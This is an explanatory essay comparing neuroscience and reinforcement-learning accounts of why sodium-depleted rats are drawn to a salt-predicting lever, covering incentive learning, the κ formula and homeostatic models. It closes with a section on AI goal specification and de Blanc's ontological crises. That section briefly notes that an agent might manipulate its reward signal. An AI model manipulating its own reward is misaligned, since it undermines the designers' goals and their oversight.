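Byrnes's salt predictor is one of several proposed explanations for why the lever changed value before the rats tasted the brine again. The others come mostly from psychologists and computational neuroscientists, who disagree about what the rat stores when it learns about the lever and how a sodium deficit acts on what it has stored.

### Why a stored value changes only gradually

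A stored value changes only when the rat meets the cue again, so it stays the same when the rat becomes sodium-depleted overnight. Dayan and Berridge write the value as V(s, m), where s is the cue and m is the animal's motivational state. The rat learned V(lever, enough sodium) and now needs V(lever, depleted), but the learning rule cannot calculate the second from the first.

McClure, Daw and Montague (2003) nevertheless treated incentive salience as a stored value of this kind. They proposed that dopamine release assigns values to objects and actions, and that another system uses these values to choose what to do. Robinson and Berridge point out that the salt lever's value should then rise gradually, as the rat repeatedly experiences the lever followed by the now pleasant brine. In their experiment, the value jumped before any such pairing.

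The sudden change in value is not explained by a general effect on vigour, which some theorists have added to their explanations, where a change in state makes an animal do everything more energetically. A more energetic rat would nibble the sugar lever harder and retreat from the salt lever faster, but the depleted rats did neither.

### A factor for the body's state

Jun Zhang and colleagues, a group that included Berridge, kept the stored value and added a factor, κ (kappa), for the animal's state at the moment it meets the cue:

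Ṽ(s) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(s′)

Here Ṽ(s) is the cue's incentive salience, r is the immediate reward that the animal has learned to expect, and V(s′) is the stored value of whatever comes next. κ is always positive. It is 1 if the animal is in the same state as during learning, more than 1 in a state of need, and less than 1 when the animal has had its fill. The term r̃ takes one of two forms:

- r̃ = κr, for rewards that become more or less attractive but do not change sign
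- r̃ = r + log κ, for rewards that change from bad to good or from good to bad

Suppose the rat has learned to expect −1 from the salt lever, and depletion raises κ to 5. Multiplying the two gives −5, so the depleted rat should avoid the lever even more than before. A smaller κ brings the value closer to zero (−0.2 if κ is 0.2), but multiplying by a positive number can't make it positive. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, instead raises the lever's value to about +0.61. With addition, the value becomes positive when κ exceeds about 2.72.

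In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the value of a cue for brine settles at −1.3. Raising κ to 4 lifts the value just above zero, but raising κ to 2 lifts it only to about −0.6. A rat with a mild sodium deficit should therefore avoid the lever less but still not approach it.

Multiplication could also reverse the sign if κ could be negative. Zhang and colleagues reject this because it would reverse the animal's preferences. If a moderate salt solution is worth −0.2 and a strong one −1, multiplying by −2 gives 0.4 and 2, so the rat would now prefer the strong solution. Adding 1.61 instead gives 1.41 and 0.61, so the rat would still prefer the moderate one.

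The weakness of this scheme is that it has no rule for choosing between multiplication and addition. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication for hunger and for drugs that amplify wanting, and addition for salt, because they already know that salt's value changes sign. A brain would need some other basis for the choice. They mention that multiplication might be enough to explain the ventral pallidum recordings, since a neuron cannot fire less than zero times a second and the response to the salt cue may only have gone from low to high. But the rats in the lever experiment went from fleeing to gnawing, so their behaviour did change sign.

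### How the factor finds the right lever

If one κ applied to every cue, depletion would also have made the sugar lever more attractive, but it did not. Zhang and colleagues therefore suppose that each appetite, such as salt or food, has its own κ, which acts mainly on cues for that appetite's reward.

This account describes the result but doesn't explain how the brain knows which cues are associated with salt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this "specificity problem" and leave it to future models.

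Dayan and Berridge show that the κ formula requires much more than a stored value. To choose the right κ, the brain must know which reward the lever predicts. It must also separate that reward from everything expected later, because κ applies only to the immediate reward, and it must know which situation comes next to look up V(s′). Together, this knowledge amounts to a world model.

They also point out that the formula describes the new value but not how the brain arrives at it. κ therefore need not compete with Byrnes's account. His salt predictor could pick out the salt lever, and log κ could measure the need circuit's response.

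*Reward Bases* (2024) proposes a model that can explain the change without a full world model. For each cue, the learner stores a separate value for each kind of reward, each with its own prediction error. It then adds these values together, with weights that depend on the body's state. The salt lever would have a salt value of 1 and a sugar value of 0, and the sugar lever the reverse. If the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1, the salt lever's total immediately changes from −1 to +1, while the sugar lever's stays the same. Like Byrnes's account, the model keeps salt separate from other rewards, but its salt value covers all the salt the learner expects in the future, while his predictor mainly responds to salt that is about to arrive.

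### Predicting the outcome and valuing it afresh

Dayan and Berridge draw a more general conclusion, that Pavlovian learning can itself be model-based. Researchers had usually assumed that only actions could draw on a model, and that a cue simply carried a stored value. In the new account, the cue makes the rat predict a particular outcome, and the rat then works out what that outcome is worth in its present state. For a lever followed immediately by brine, with nothing important afterwards, the calculation is:

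V(lever, m) = P(brine | lever) × r(brine, m)

The first term on the right is the probability that brine will follow the lever. The rat learned this probability in training, and it is the same in both states. The second term is the worth of brine in state m, and only this term changes with depletion. The sugar lever leads to a different outcome, so its value stays the same without any further assumption.

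It is unclear how the rat gets r(brine, depleted), the reward value of brine when it is short of sodium. Dayan and Berridge compare the rat's predictions to a branching tree with remembered values as its leaves. All the remembered values for intense salt are unpleasant, so a pleasant value would have to come from somewhere other than memory. They suspect that evolution has supplied it through circuits below the cortex, since rats without most of their neocortex could still use latent learning about salt. But they say nobody has yet worked out a full algorithm for this kind of valuation.

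Dayan and Berridge suggest one explanation that comes from Pavlov, who thought that a cue activates some of the same sensory regions as the outcome it predicts. If the lever partly activates the brain's representation of a salty taste, innate circuits could respond to that activity much as they respond to salt on the tongue. This would explain why the rats licked at nothing when the lever appeared. However, the cue never fully substitutes for the outcome. In one experiment they describe, hungry rats learned that the arrival of another rat meant food was coming. They approached and groomed the other rat but did not try to eat it.

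Dayan and Berridge also suggest that a prediction may lose detail over long training, which they call *defocusing*. A cue that once predicted a particular food comes to predict only "tasty food", which could explain why animals sometimes keep responding to a cue after its reward has become worthless. If the same happened to the salt lever, it would predict only "something nasty", without the information about salt that the need circuit requires. Rats with several hundred pairings should then respond less to sodium depletion than rats with fifty. A salt predictor like Byrnes's would not lose accuracy with extra training. The test might still be inconclusive, because Dayan and Berridge think that bodily needs may engage revaluation more directly than learned aversions do.

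They also infer that dopamine can reflect model-based predictions and not only stored values. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of male rats that had learned a cue for food. Once the rats had eaten their fill, the cue released less dopamine, even though the rats had not experienced the cue together with the less desirable food. By contrast, Cone and colleagues' salt cue released no dopamine in sodium-depleted rats that had learned about it when they had enough sodium. Past experience may explain the difference, because laboratory rats have often eaten until nearly full and so have had many chances to learn what food is worth in that state. Dayan and Berridge give this as a reason for using salt rather than food in such experiments.

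Byrnes dislikes the label "model-based". In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he describes the contrast between model-based and model-free learning as one of the concepts neuroscientists have borrowed from AI, whether or not it suits the brain. In his account, the rat learns to predict salt but a hardwired rule determines what salt is worth, so calling the whole process model-based implies that the rat learned both.

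Dayan and Berridge have a partial reply, since they give preprogrammed circuits an essential role. Robinson and Berridge also distinguish the rat's sensory memory of saltiness from its memories of how good or bad salt was, and argue that only the first could have made the lever attractive. The two sides therefore largely agree on what is learned and what is innate, but disagree about the form of the learned part. Dayan and Berridge allow for a model that can follow a chain of events to a distant outcome, while Byrnes thinks that a narrow predictor of imminent salt is enough.

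### Value as distance from a set point

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin proposed in 2014, offers a way to calculate the missing value r(brine, depleted). In this theory the body has a set point for each thing it regulates, such as sodium or water. Drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points together, and an outcome is rewarding if it reduces D. In a simple version:

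D = √((h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)² + …)

reward = D before the outcome − D after it

Each h* is a set point, and each h is the body's present level. Suppose a rat is 3 units short of sodium and otherwise in balance, and a squirt of brine supplies 2 units. D falls from 3 to 1, so the reward is +2. If the rat is already at its sodium set point, the same squirt raises D from 0 to 2, so the reward is −2. The formula produces this change of sign without requiring a choice between multiplication and addition.

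The formula alone does not explain the rats' behaviour at the lever. It gives the reward when brine arrives, and a temporal-difference learner using this reward would have stored a negative value during training, like any other such learner. The explanation also needs a prediction that brine is coming, which Dayan and Berridge's account provides. The two theories are therefore complementary, with the formula giving the value of the predicted brine.

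The combined account still depends on the rat knowing what brine would do to its body. The rat might have learned this in training. Brine adds the same amount of sodium whether or not the rat is short of it, so fifty disgusting squirts could in principle have taught the rat how much a squirt adds, even if brine had never relieved a shortage. Alternatively, the brain may have an innate rule that a salty taste means more sodium. Lee and colleagues' stomach-tube experiment suggests that taste plays a large role. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* also treats taste as the brain's estimate of what a drink will do to the body.

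An experimenter could separate these possibilities by training rats whose stomachs drain through an opening, so that they taste brine but absorb very little of it. If rats learn the effect of brine by absorbing it, the salt lever should not attract them much during their first sodium deficit. If the taste has an innate meaning, the lever should attract them as strongly as it attracted the rats in the original experiment. In that case, the theory would use much the same rule as Byrnes's, with a precise formula for the strength of the response.

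The simple version also makes a questionable prediction about sugar. Suppose a rat is 2 units short of energy, and some sugar supplies 1. If the rat has enough sodium, D falls from 2 to 1, so the reward is 1. If it is also 3 units short of sodium, D falls only from √13 to √10, so the reward is about 0.44. Sodium depletion should therefore make the sugar lever less than half as attractive, but the rats approached it about as much as before. The experiment gives no sign that one need suppresses the cue for another, though with twelve rats a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed, and a different formula for D would weaken the predicted effect.

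### Moderate and intense salt

Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, start from the finding that sodium-depleted rats like both moderate and intense salt but prefer the moderate. If saltiness were good in proportion to the need for sodium, a depleted rat should prefer the saltiest solution it can find. The finding would be a serious problem for any account with a single need for salt and a single measure of saltiness.

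The evidence that sodium-depleted rats prefer moderate salt is fairly weak. Smith and Read attribute the finding to the 2009 paper by Jun Zhang and colleagues. But that paper makes a general argument that an animal's order of preference usually stays the same when the values change sign, and does not report a test in which depleted rats chose between salt solutions. Other results are mixed. Mice with artificially activated salt-appetite neurons preferred weak saline to strong, but Stellar's rats on DOCA ran fast for every concentration. The preference for moderate salt is plausible, but it needs a direct test, ideally with cues, because the lever experiment used only one strength of brine.

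If the finding holds, it is consistent with the additive κ formula, which adds the same amount to both solutions and so preserves their order. But it counts against the simplest form of Byrnes's account, in which the need circuit multiplies a prediction of salt by the need. If the prediction is stronger for saltier solutions, the most intense brine should be the most attractive. Byrnes could avoid this problem by adding a predictor of disgust, which he already allows for.

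Smith and Read's solution is similar. They use multiplication throughout but suppose that a salt solution has several attributes, each with its own bodily signal:

value = κ(sodium) × r(sodium) + κ(harm) × r(harm)

The second term represents the danger of too much salt in the blood. In their example, the moderate solution scores 0.5 for sodium and 0 for harm, and the strong one scores 1 for sodium and −1 for harm. The weight on harm is always 2. When the weight on sodium is 0, the moderate solution is worth 0 and the strong one −2. When the sodium weight is 1, the values are 0.5 and −1. When it is 3, they are 1.5 and 1, so the strong solution is now attractive, but the rat still prefers the moderate one. Sugar would have a separate term, which a lack of sodium does not affect.

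The lever experiment weakly supports something like this explanation. The depleted rats still showed some disgust at the brine, as if a weaker dislike remained beneath the new liking. Yameng Zhang's mice also had separate neurons for wanting sodium and for tolerating bad tastes. Smith and Read's weight on harm may therefore fall during depletion instead of staying fixed, which would make strong salt attractive at a milder deficit than their numbers imply.

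Homeostatic reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern if strong brine also depletes the body's water. For a rat 3 units short of sodium, a moderate drink that supplies 1 unit of sodium and uses no water has a value of 1. A strong drink that supplies 2 units of sodium but uses 2 units of water has a value of about 0.76. Both drinks are attractive, but the moderate one is better. However, under the same formula any salt is unpleasant to a rat with enough sodium, whereas many such rats like weak saline.

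In both Smith and Read's account and this version of homeostatic reinforcement learning, the preference reverses if the need is great enough. At a sodium weight of 5, Smith and Read's solutions are worth 2.5 and 3. Smith and Read acknowledge this problem but reply that an animal would probably die before its need reached that level. That could be true, but nobody has measured these weights, so the reversal could equally occur well within the range of need that furosemide produces. The additive κ formula never reverses the preference. Offering depleted rats a moderate and a strong solution at several levels of deficit would therefore test the two kinds of account, provided the experimenters recorded each rat's first choice, before it had learned from drinking.

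### Deficits that nobody noticed

All these accounts assume that the rats had no useful experience of salt while low on sodium. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes raises the possibility that slight deficits and faintly salty food had already taught the valence predictor that salt is good when sodium is low, and that the predictor applied this to the brine. Explaining the rats' response to the lever would then not require a separate salt predictor or an innate rule about expected salt, but the rats would still have needed an innate response to the actual taste to learn that salt is good in a deficit.

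Whether the rat could generalise that far depends on how it compares situations. If it had learned that salt gets better as the deficit gets worse, it might extend this trend to severe deficits and strong brine. But a rat that relied on its most similar memory would recall the fifty squirts of the same brine and stay away. The hypothesis therefore requires a trend learned from faint, rare experiences to outweigh strong, recent ones.

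Experiments with sugar suggest that rats do not generalise so freely. Rats that learned to press a lever for sugar solution while hungry do not press more for it when later tested thirsty, unless they have already drunk it while thirsty. They do not need that experience if the solution is more dilute. Dickinson and Balleine think this is because dilute sugar solution tastes much like plain water, which rats have often drunk when thirsty. If rats cannot extend what they know about water to a sweeter drink, it seems unlikely that they could extend what they know about chow to 9 per cent brine. The comparison is imperfect, because sweetness makes a drink taste of something new, whereas brine is a stronger version of a taste the rats already knew.

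Generalisation should also weaken the more a situation differs from what the rat has already experienced. A cue for mild saline should become attractive more readily than a cue for intense brine, and rats that have been put through a few slight sodium deficits should respond more strongly than rats that have not. Neither result would prove the hypothesis, since a first deficit also strengthens the response to later ones. The test proposed earlier, a steady infusion of sodium from weaning onwards, would give clearer evidence.

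### An experiment with two cues

Most of these accounts make the same prediction for a single lever, so repeating the original experiment would do little to separate them. An experiment in which one lever appears, then a second, and then brine would help more. The accounts make different predictions about the first lever in that sequence, because they differ in how far back from the brine a sodium deficit can change a cue's value.

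If brine is worth −1 in training and γ is 0.9, the first lever has a stored value of −0.9. A κ of 5 raises the second lever's value to +0.61. The first lever stays at −0.9, because κ acts only on the immediate reward and no salt comes immediately after that lever. The depleted rat should therefore back away from the first lever and rush to the second. A rat that can use its world model to look ahead to the brine would value the first lever at 0.9 × 0.61, or about +0.55, and should approach both levers.

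| Account | First of two levers | Second of two levers | Single lever, after a lifelong sodium infusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value alone | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| κ formula | Avoid | Approach | Approach |
| Model-based, looking all the way ahead | Approach | Approach | Approach |
| *Reward Bases* | Approach | Approach | Approach |
| Byrnes's salt predictor | Little or no approach | Approach | Approach |
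| Generalisation from slight deficits | Depends on whether the first lever makes the rat think of salt | Approach | Avoid |

In a similar experiment, Zhang and colleagues taught rats that two cues in succession preceded sugar, and recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum. These neurons normally responded most to the first cue. Amphetamine given just before the test, or a course of large doses that ended a month earlier, shifted their response towards the second cue. The shift appeared the first time the rats met the cues in the new condition, so it did not depend on relearning. The κ formula predicts this shift, but this interpretation depends on the assumption that the first cue carries most of the information and the second triggers most of the wanting. Zhang and colleagues admit that their conclusion would be weaker if that were wrong.

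They also argue from timing. In related experiments, a cue for sugar made rats press harder only while it was present, even though the drug that amplified the cue's effect was still acting after it ended. An animal that had used a full model to work out its goal's new value would presumably keep wanting the goal after the cue ended. Dayan and Berridge also describe evidence that distant cues change less: when a food loses its value, animals immediately respond less to a cue that came directly before it, but a cue learned only through another cue loses much less of its effect. Both findings suggest that the first of two salt levers would change little, which would favour the κ formula and Byrnes's predictor. However, neither experiment put animals in a new state of need.

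If the rats approached the first lever, a further step would distinguish a full world model from *Reward Bases*. After training, while the rats still had enough sodium, the experimenter would show them the second lever several times without the first lever or the brine. A rat with a full model should then expect no brine after the first lever either, and ignore that lever in the first deficit. In *Reward Bases*, the salt value stored for the first lever would not change until the rat saw that lever again, so the rat should still approach it.

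## When rats must taste first

Robinson and Berridge's rats received brine or sugar whether or not they touched the levers, but outside a laboratory a rat usually has to work for its food and drink. From the 1980s onwards, Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues at the University of Cambridge trained rats to work for a reward, changed what the rats needed, and watched whether they worked any harder. Often the rats carried on as before until they had tasted the reward in their new state. Dickinson called this *incentive learning*, because the rat learns how good the reward is in a given state of need. Robinson and Berridge's rats, however, rushed to the brine lever in their first sodium deficit, before they had tasted brine in that state. The question is why a new need sometimes changes a rat's learned behaviour immediately and sometimes only after the rat has tasted the reward.

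### Thirsty rats and sugar water

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes the original experiments, which Dickinson ran with G. R. Dawson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and gave them back the lever and chain, which no longer produced anything. A thirsty rat that knew what each action used to produce should favour the one for sugar water, but these rats did so only if they had already consumed both rewards while thirsty.

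According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the rats had no lever or chain during the earlier tasting, so it could not have taught them anything about pressing. Other rats had the same sessions while hungry and did not benefit. The rats therefore had to find out what drinking sugar water was like when they were thirsty, and familiarity with it was not enough.

Lopez and colleagues showed that rats must also learn when a reward has become less valuable. Their 32 rats spent six days alternating between thirst and free access to water. Half the rats tried a flavoured sugar or starch solution on the thirsty days, and half on the free-water days. All then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. Finally, the researchers gave half of each group free water and tested every rat for 30 minutes with a lever that produced nothing.

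| State when the rats first tried the solution | State at the test | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |

The third group no longer needed a drink but worked for it as hard as ever. Only the fourth group, which had tasted the solution when not thirsty, pressed reliably less than the others. Once the lever worked again, both groups with free water pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty groups. The drink had therefore lost some of its value for the third group too, but those rats did not press less until the lever worked again.

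Habit cannot explain the difference, because the third and fourth groups had identical lever training. Lopez and colleagues also let 24 rats try one solution while thirsty and the other while not thirsty, then trained them to press a lever for one and pull a chain for the other. When these rats had free water, they did less of the action that had produced the solution they had tried without thirst, so they evidently knew which action produced which solution.

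*Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) reports the same pattern in rats that went from having enough water to being thirsty. The closest parallel to the salt lever is an experiment by Hendersen and Graham, described by Lopez and colleagues, in which rats in a hot environment learned to avoid a heat lamp. In the cold, the lamp's warmth should have changed from bad to good, as brine did, but the rats kept avoiding the lamp unless they had already experienced it in the cold.

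### The lever and the flap

In 1992 Balleine noticed that hunger affected two actions differently in the same rats. The rats pressed a lever to get food, then pushed open a flap to reach it. Rats that had learned this while hungry still pressed the lever often when they were full, but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had learned it while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but opened the flap often. *Preference vs Aversion*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, concludes that animals have two partly independent motivational systems, one based on bodily needs and the other on learned preferences.

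The flap might have mattered because it smelled of food or because it was the last step before eating. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1995 study by Balleine and others that separated these possibilities. When the researchers removed the flap, making the lever press the last step, a change in hunger affected pressing immediately. They then made rats perform two actions in a row for a food pellet, such as pressing the lever and then pulling the chain. Rats that had eaten their fill did less of the second action but just as much of the first. If they had also tasted the pellets while full, they did less of the first action too. Some rats started with the lever and others with the chain, so the difference depended on the order of the actions, not the device.

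Balleine and colleagues found the same pattern in 2005 when they put rats off the reward by making them ill. Sixteen thirsty rats performed two actions in sequence for sugar water. Half received an injection of lithium chloride straight afterwards, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no reward available, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second much less often. In another 16 rats, all of which had been ill, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but not the second.

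The first action was close to the reward, as rats were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first. Even a single intervening step can therefore prevent a change in value from affecting an action.

An earlier result from Robert Rescorla seemed to contradict this work. His rats became ill once after consuming a food or drink, and they then immediately did less of the action that had produced it, without having to taste it again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his apparatus had no flap, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last step. This difference could plausibly reconcile the results, and adding a flap to Rescorla's procedure would test that explanation.

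These chains are the closest existing evidence on how rats would treat two salt levers in succession. A change in the reward's value immediately affected the last step but not the one before it, as we would expect from the κ formula and Byrnes's salt predictor. A rat that looked all the way ahead and revalued the reward should have changed both steps. But the chains consisted of actions, and none of these rats had a need it had never experienced before, so the experiment with two salt levers would still be worth doing.

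### What pressing for salt meant

Krieckhaus and Wolf's sodium-depleted rats seem to be an exception, because they pressed the lever more if it had once produced sodium. A simple explanation is that they wanted salt and remembered that pressing produced it. Dickinson and D. J. Nicholas tested this explanation in *Irrelevant Incentive Learning during Instrumental Conditioning* (1983).

They first confirmed the effect. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either a sodium solution or one without sodium. The rats that had received sodium later pressed faster than the others when short of sodium, but not when short of food or water. The effect therefore depends on the reward matching the need.

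Dickinson and Nicholas then tested whether it mattered that pressing the lever had produced the salt. In Byrnes's simplified description of the design, salt water was behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the salt door, while the water door opened by itself. For others, pressing opened the water door and the salt door opened by itself. Both doors opened equally often. When the researchers depleted the rats of sodium and sealed the doors, the two groups pressed equally, whether or not pressing had ever produced salt. Both groups pressed more than rats with enough sodium, and rats that had tasted the salt more often pressed more.

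In 1986 Dickinson tested this another way, by varying how closely the reward depended on pressing. Some rats earned their solution after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing brought more of it. Others earned it for the first press after a certain time, so extra presses gained them little. Sodium-depleted rats again pressed more if their solution had contained sodium instead of potassium, and the difference was about the same under both arrangements. If the effect came from knowing that presses produce salt, it should probably have been larger when the reward depended more on pressing.

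Krieckhaus and Wolf's finding of latent learning still holds, since their rats must have remembered the taste. But the extra pressing does not show that the rats knew how to get salt, because they may have connected salt only with the box, as Stouffer's rats connected it with a compartment.

According to Byrnes, the rat presses the lever because just being in the box, and perhaps looking at the door, makes it weakly expect salt. In a salt-depleted rat, that expectation produces positive valence, which encourages whatever the rat is thinking of doing, and pressing the lever is an obvious thing to do there.

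This explanation fits the equal pressing, but Byrnes worked it out after the results were known. Its prediction could be tested by training rats to press one lever for a sodium solution and another for a potassium solution in the same box. If sodium depletion only makes the rats more active, they should press both levers more, but if they know which lever produces salt, they should favour that one.

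### When rats do not need to taste first

Shipley and Colwill (1996) failed to reproduce the original result with sugar water. Their rats, trained hungry and tested thirsty, favoured the sugar-water action immediately. According to Byrnes, the results differed because Shipley and Colwill used a weaker solution, and Dickinson and Balleine got Shipley and Colwill's result when they diluted their own.

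Dickinson and Balleine suspect that the weak solution tasted like water to the rats. If so, the exception is another case of incentive learning, because the rats had learned how good water is when they are thirsty before the experiment began. But the weak solution might instead have made the rats expect the taste of water, to which an innate thirst circuit could respond directly. Rats raised with constant access to water could not have learned how good it is when they are thirsty. If they also favoured the weak solution at once, the innate explanation would become more likely.

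The direction of the change between thirst and hunger can matter too. When thirsty rats learned one action for sugar water and another for saline, they favoured the sugar action as soon as they became hungry, without a separate tasting session. This is probably because thirsty rats eat less dry food, so these rats may have been somewhat hungry during training and already learned that sugar is good in that state.

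Dickinson noticed a similar gap between wanting and disgust in himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon for the first time, and later drank too much red wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and walked back to the watermelon stall. *Preference vs Aversion* quotes Dickinson and Balleine's account, in which his appetite faded only when he saw the "sliced, juicy, rosy-red segments". He took a bite, found it disgusting, and never ate watermelon again.

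The illness had apparently changed how he would react to watermelon in front of him, but not his plan to get some. His walk corresponds to the first action in the rats' chain, and taking a bite corresponds to the last. This is only an anecdote, and he could have forgotten how ill he had felt until he saw the fruit. Still, it helps us imagine how a rat could work for something it would refuse a moment later.

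### Learning a goal's value through pleasure

Dickinson and Balleine think that a need affects the value of a goal through pleasure. A thirsty rat enjoys sugar water more than a hungry rat does. By drinking it while thirsty, the rat learns that sugar water is especially good in that state, and can then use this value when deciding whether to press a lever for it. Until then, the rat relies on the value it gave sugar water before it became thirsty.

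This makes sense of the tasting sessions, which each gave the rats the feeling they needed to learn from. Lopez and colleagues cite Berridge's finding that hunger increases rats' pleasant reactions to nutritious solutions, as sodium depletion does for saline, but they knew of no direct evidence that thirst, the subject of their own experiments, has this effect.

Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever before they had enjoyed any brine, so pleasure from the brine cannot explain their approach. Balleine and colleagues allow for a second, Pavlovian process to explain why the last action in a sequence changes as soon as the reward's value does. The sight of the lever or chain nearest the reward may act as a cue that makes the rat more eager to press or pull it. If the reward loses its value, the cue loses its effect without any further tasting. On this view, the salt lever engaged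 only the Pavlovian process, while the first action in a sequence depends on value learned by tasting.

Some evidence suggests that the brain separates the two processes. Balleine and colleagues describe work by Corbit, Muir and Balleine in which damage to the shell of the nucleus accumbens stopped food cues from influencing how much rats worked, but the rats still worked less for a food they had just eaten their fill of. Damage to the core had the opposite effects. The shell is also one possible location of the salt predictor, but nobody has tested whether damage to the shell would stop the salt lever from becoming attractive.

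Balleine and colleagues also consider a one-process explanation. The last action in a chain might remind the rat of the reward's most noticeable features, such as a strong sweet taste, while the first action might remind it only of vaguer ones. Illness would mainly make the noticeable features disgusting, and tasting the reward again would spread that disgust to the vaguer ones. This could explain how rats behave in the chains, but it does not explain how a salty taste that had always been unpleasant became attractive in a new state of need.

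### How far ahead a prediction reaches

Byrnes agrees with much of Dickinson and Balleine's theory. In his terms, pleasure is the ground-truth signal that trains the valence predictor. But he thinks the distinction between near and far outcomes matters more than the one between cues and actions. He proposes that predictors of specific bodily events, such as the salt predictor, respond strongly only when the event is imminent, while the valence predictor can respond to a plan whose benefits are much further away.

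He illustrates this with someone whose crush has agreed to date them once they have a proper job. Two months later, the prospect still motivates them to check the spelling of a cover letter, so its valence has spread to that dull task. But their heart does not race when they press the spell-check button, though it would if the crush were about to walk in.

A made-up example shows how this could produce the rats' behaviour. Suppose the salt prediction halves for each second before the brine arrives, while the valence predictor's estimate shrinks by only 2 per cent per second. When brine is about to arrive, the salt prediction is 1 and the estimate is −0.9. Five seconds earlier, the salt prediction is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and the estimate is −0.9 × 0.98⁵, or about −0.81. If a need circuit added twice the salt prediction to the estimate, it would add +2 just before the brine arrived but only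 about +0.06 five seconds earlier. A depleted rat would then be eager for brine that was about to arrive but unwilling to start on a plan to get it.

The salt lever appeared eight seconds before the brine, but Byrnes does not count this as a delay because the cue lasted until the brine arrived. In Dickinson's experiments, however, the rat had to leave the lever, walk to the reward and open a flap.

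Other research makes the idea plausible. A gap of even a few seconds between a cue and an electric shock makes it harder for animals to connect them, and people who train pets with a clicker know that fractions of a second matter. But these facts are mainly about how associations form, and they don't show that a salt prediction, once learned, fades faster than a general prediction of value.

The chain experiments also don't show whether time matters, because the first action was further from the reward in time and was also followed by another action. An experimenter could separate these by training rats with a single lever and varying the delay before the reward, with nothing to do in between. A change in need should affect pressing less as the delay grows if time matters, but should affect it at every delay if the extra action matters.

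Byrnes also considers whether salt may have a better predictor than thirst does. He thinks rats still need incentive learning when the reward is salt, though he cites no particular experiment. Dickinson and Nicholas's results support him, since needing salt did not make rats favour an action that had produced it. So how close the outcome is seems to matter more than whether the need is for salt.

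In January 2026, Byrnes added a correction saying that he had oversimplified. After Dickinson gagged on the watermelon, the idea of eating it would probably have turned his stomach. If so, even a distant plan triggered a specific prediction of nausea. Byrnes still thinks valence predictions generally extend further, but he no longer thinks specific predictions always fade so quickly, at least in people.

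He suggests two reasons why the bite might have made the difference. The brain may have several nausea predictors, and one that already responded could have trained another. Or the illness may at first have taught a predictor to respond only to signals from real watermelon, such as its smell. Biting into watermelon would then have taught it to respond also to signals that are active when a person imagines the fruit.

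Under the second suggestion, a plan would fail to trigger a prediction because the reward was only imagined, no matter how soon it was due, and more experience could remove this limit. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. If predictors can differ in their reach and train one another, almost any pattern of results could fit the theory.

### Conditions for the hardwired link

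The best-supported condition is that the outcome must be close. Changes in hunger and illness both affected the last action in a chain immediately, but affected the first only after tasting. Byrnes conjectures that "close" means within seconds. Nobody appears to have varied the delay between a salt cue and the brine to find out how long it can be before a first salt deficit no longer makes the cue attractive.

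A distinctive cue also seems to matter, because it determines what becomes attractive. The salt lever was easy to tell from the control lever, which depleted rats ignored. Dickinson and Nicholas's rats tasted salt and water in the same box, and their need made them press whether or not pressing had ever produced salt. Without a clear cue, the need plausibly makes an animal more active in general but leaves its choice of action to chance. This is conjecture until someone gives depleted rats a choice between a salt lever and another lever they have worked equally hard at.

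A dedicated sense is the least certain condition. The taste of sodium gives a salt predictor something to learn from. Strong sugar water relieves thirst, but its sweetness does not identify it as a source of water, which might be why thirsty rats had to learn its value. But hunger immediately changed how often Balleine's rats opened the flap for a food they had never eaten while hungry, even though no single taste marks something as food. Many tastes and smells may together mark it as food, or the rats may have generalised from a lifetime of eating. A fairer test would compare salt with a reward that repairs a deficit but has no recognisable taste, using the same cue and delay for both.

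## Giving an AI a goal over concepts it has learned

In Byrnes's account, the rat's salt predictor learns from a taste receptor, and an engineer can likewise give an AI a sensor to learn from. But most goals worth giving an AI concern things in the world, such as chargers or people. The AI represents these things with unlabelled variables that change as it learns, so the engineer's rule has to find the right variables and keep track of them.

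### When the model under a goal changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) imagines an agent that understands the world through classical physics and has to keep a region at a fixed temperature. Its goal refers to the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer work out how good any situation is. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things that a model contains.

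One way out is to define the goal by what the agent's sensors report, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is a proxy that the agent might manipulate. He proposed translating the goal instead. For each state s of the new model, a mapping φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state t of the old one, and s inherits the worth of those old states:

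U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

To find φ, a program searches for the translation that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. Translating a state into the other model, applying an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as applying the action in the original model. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings.

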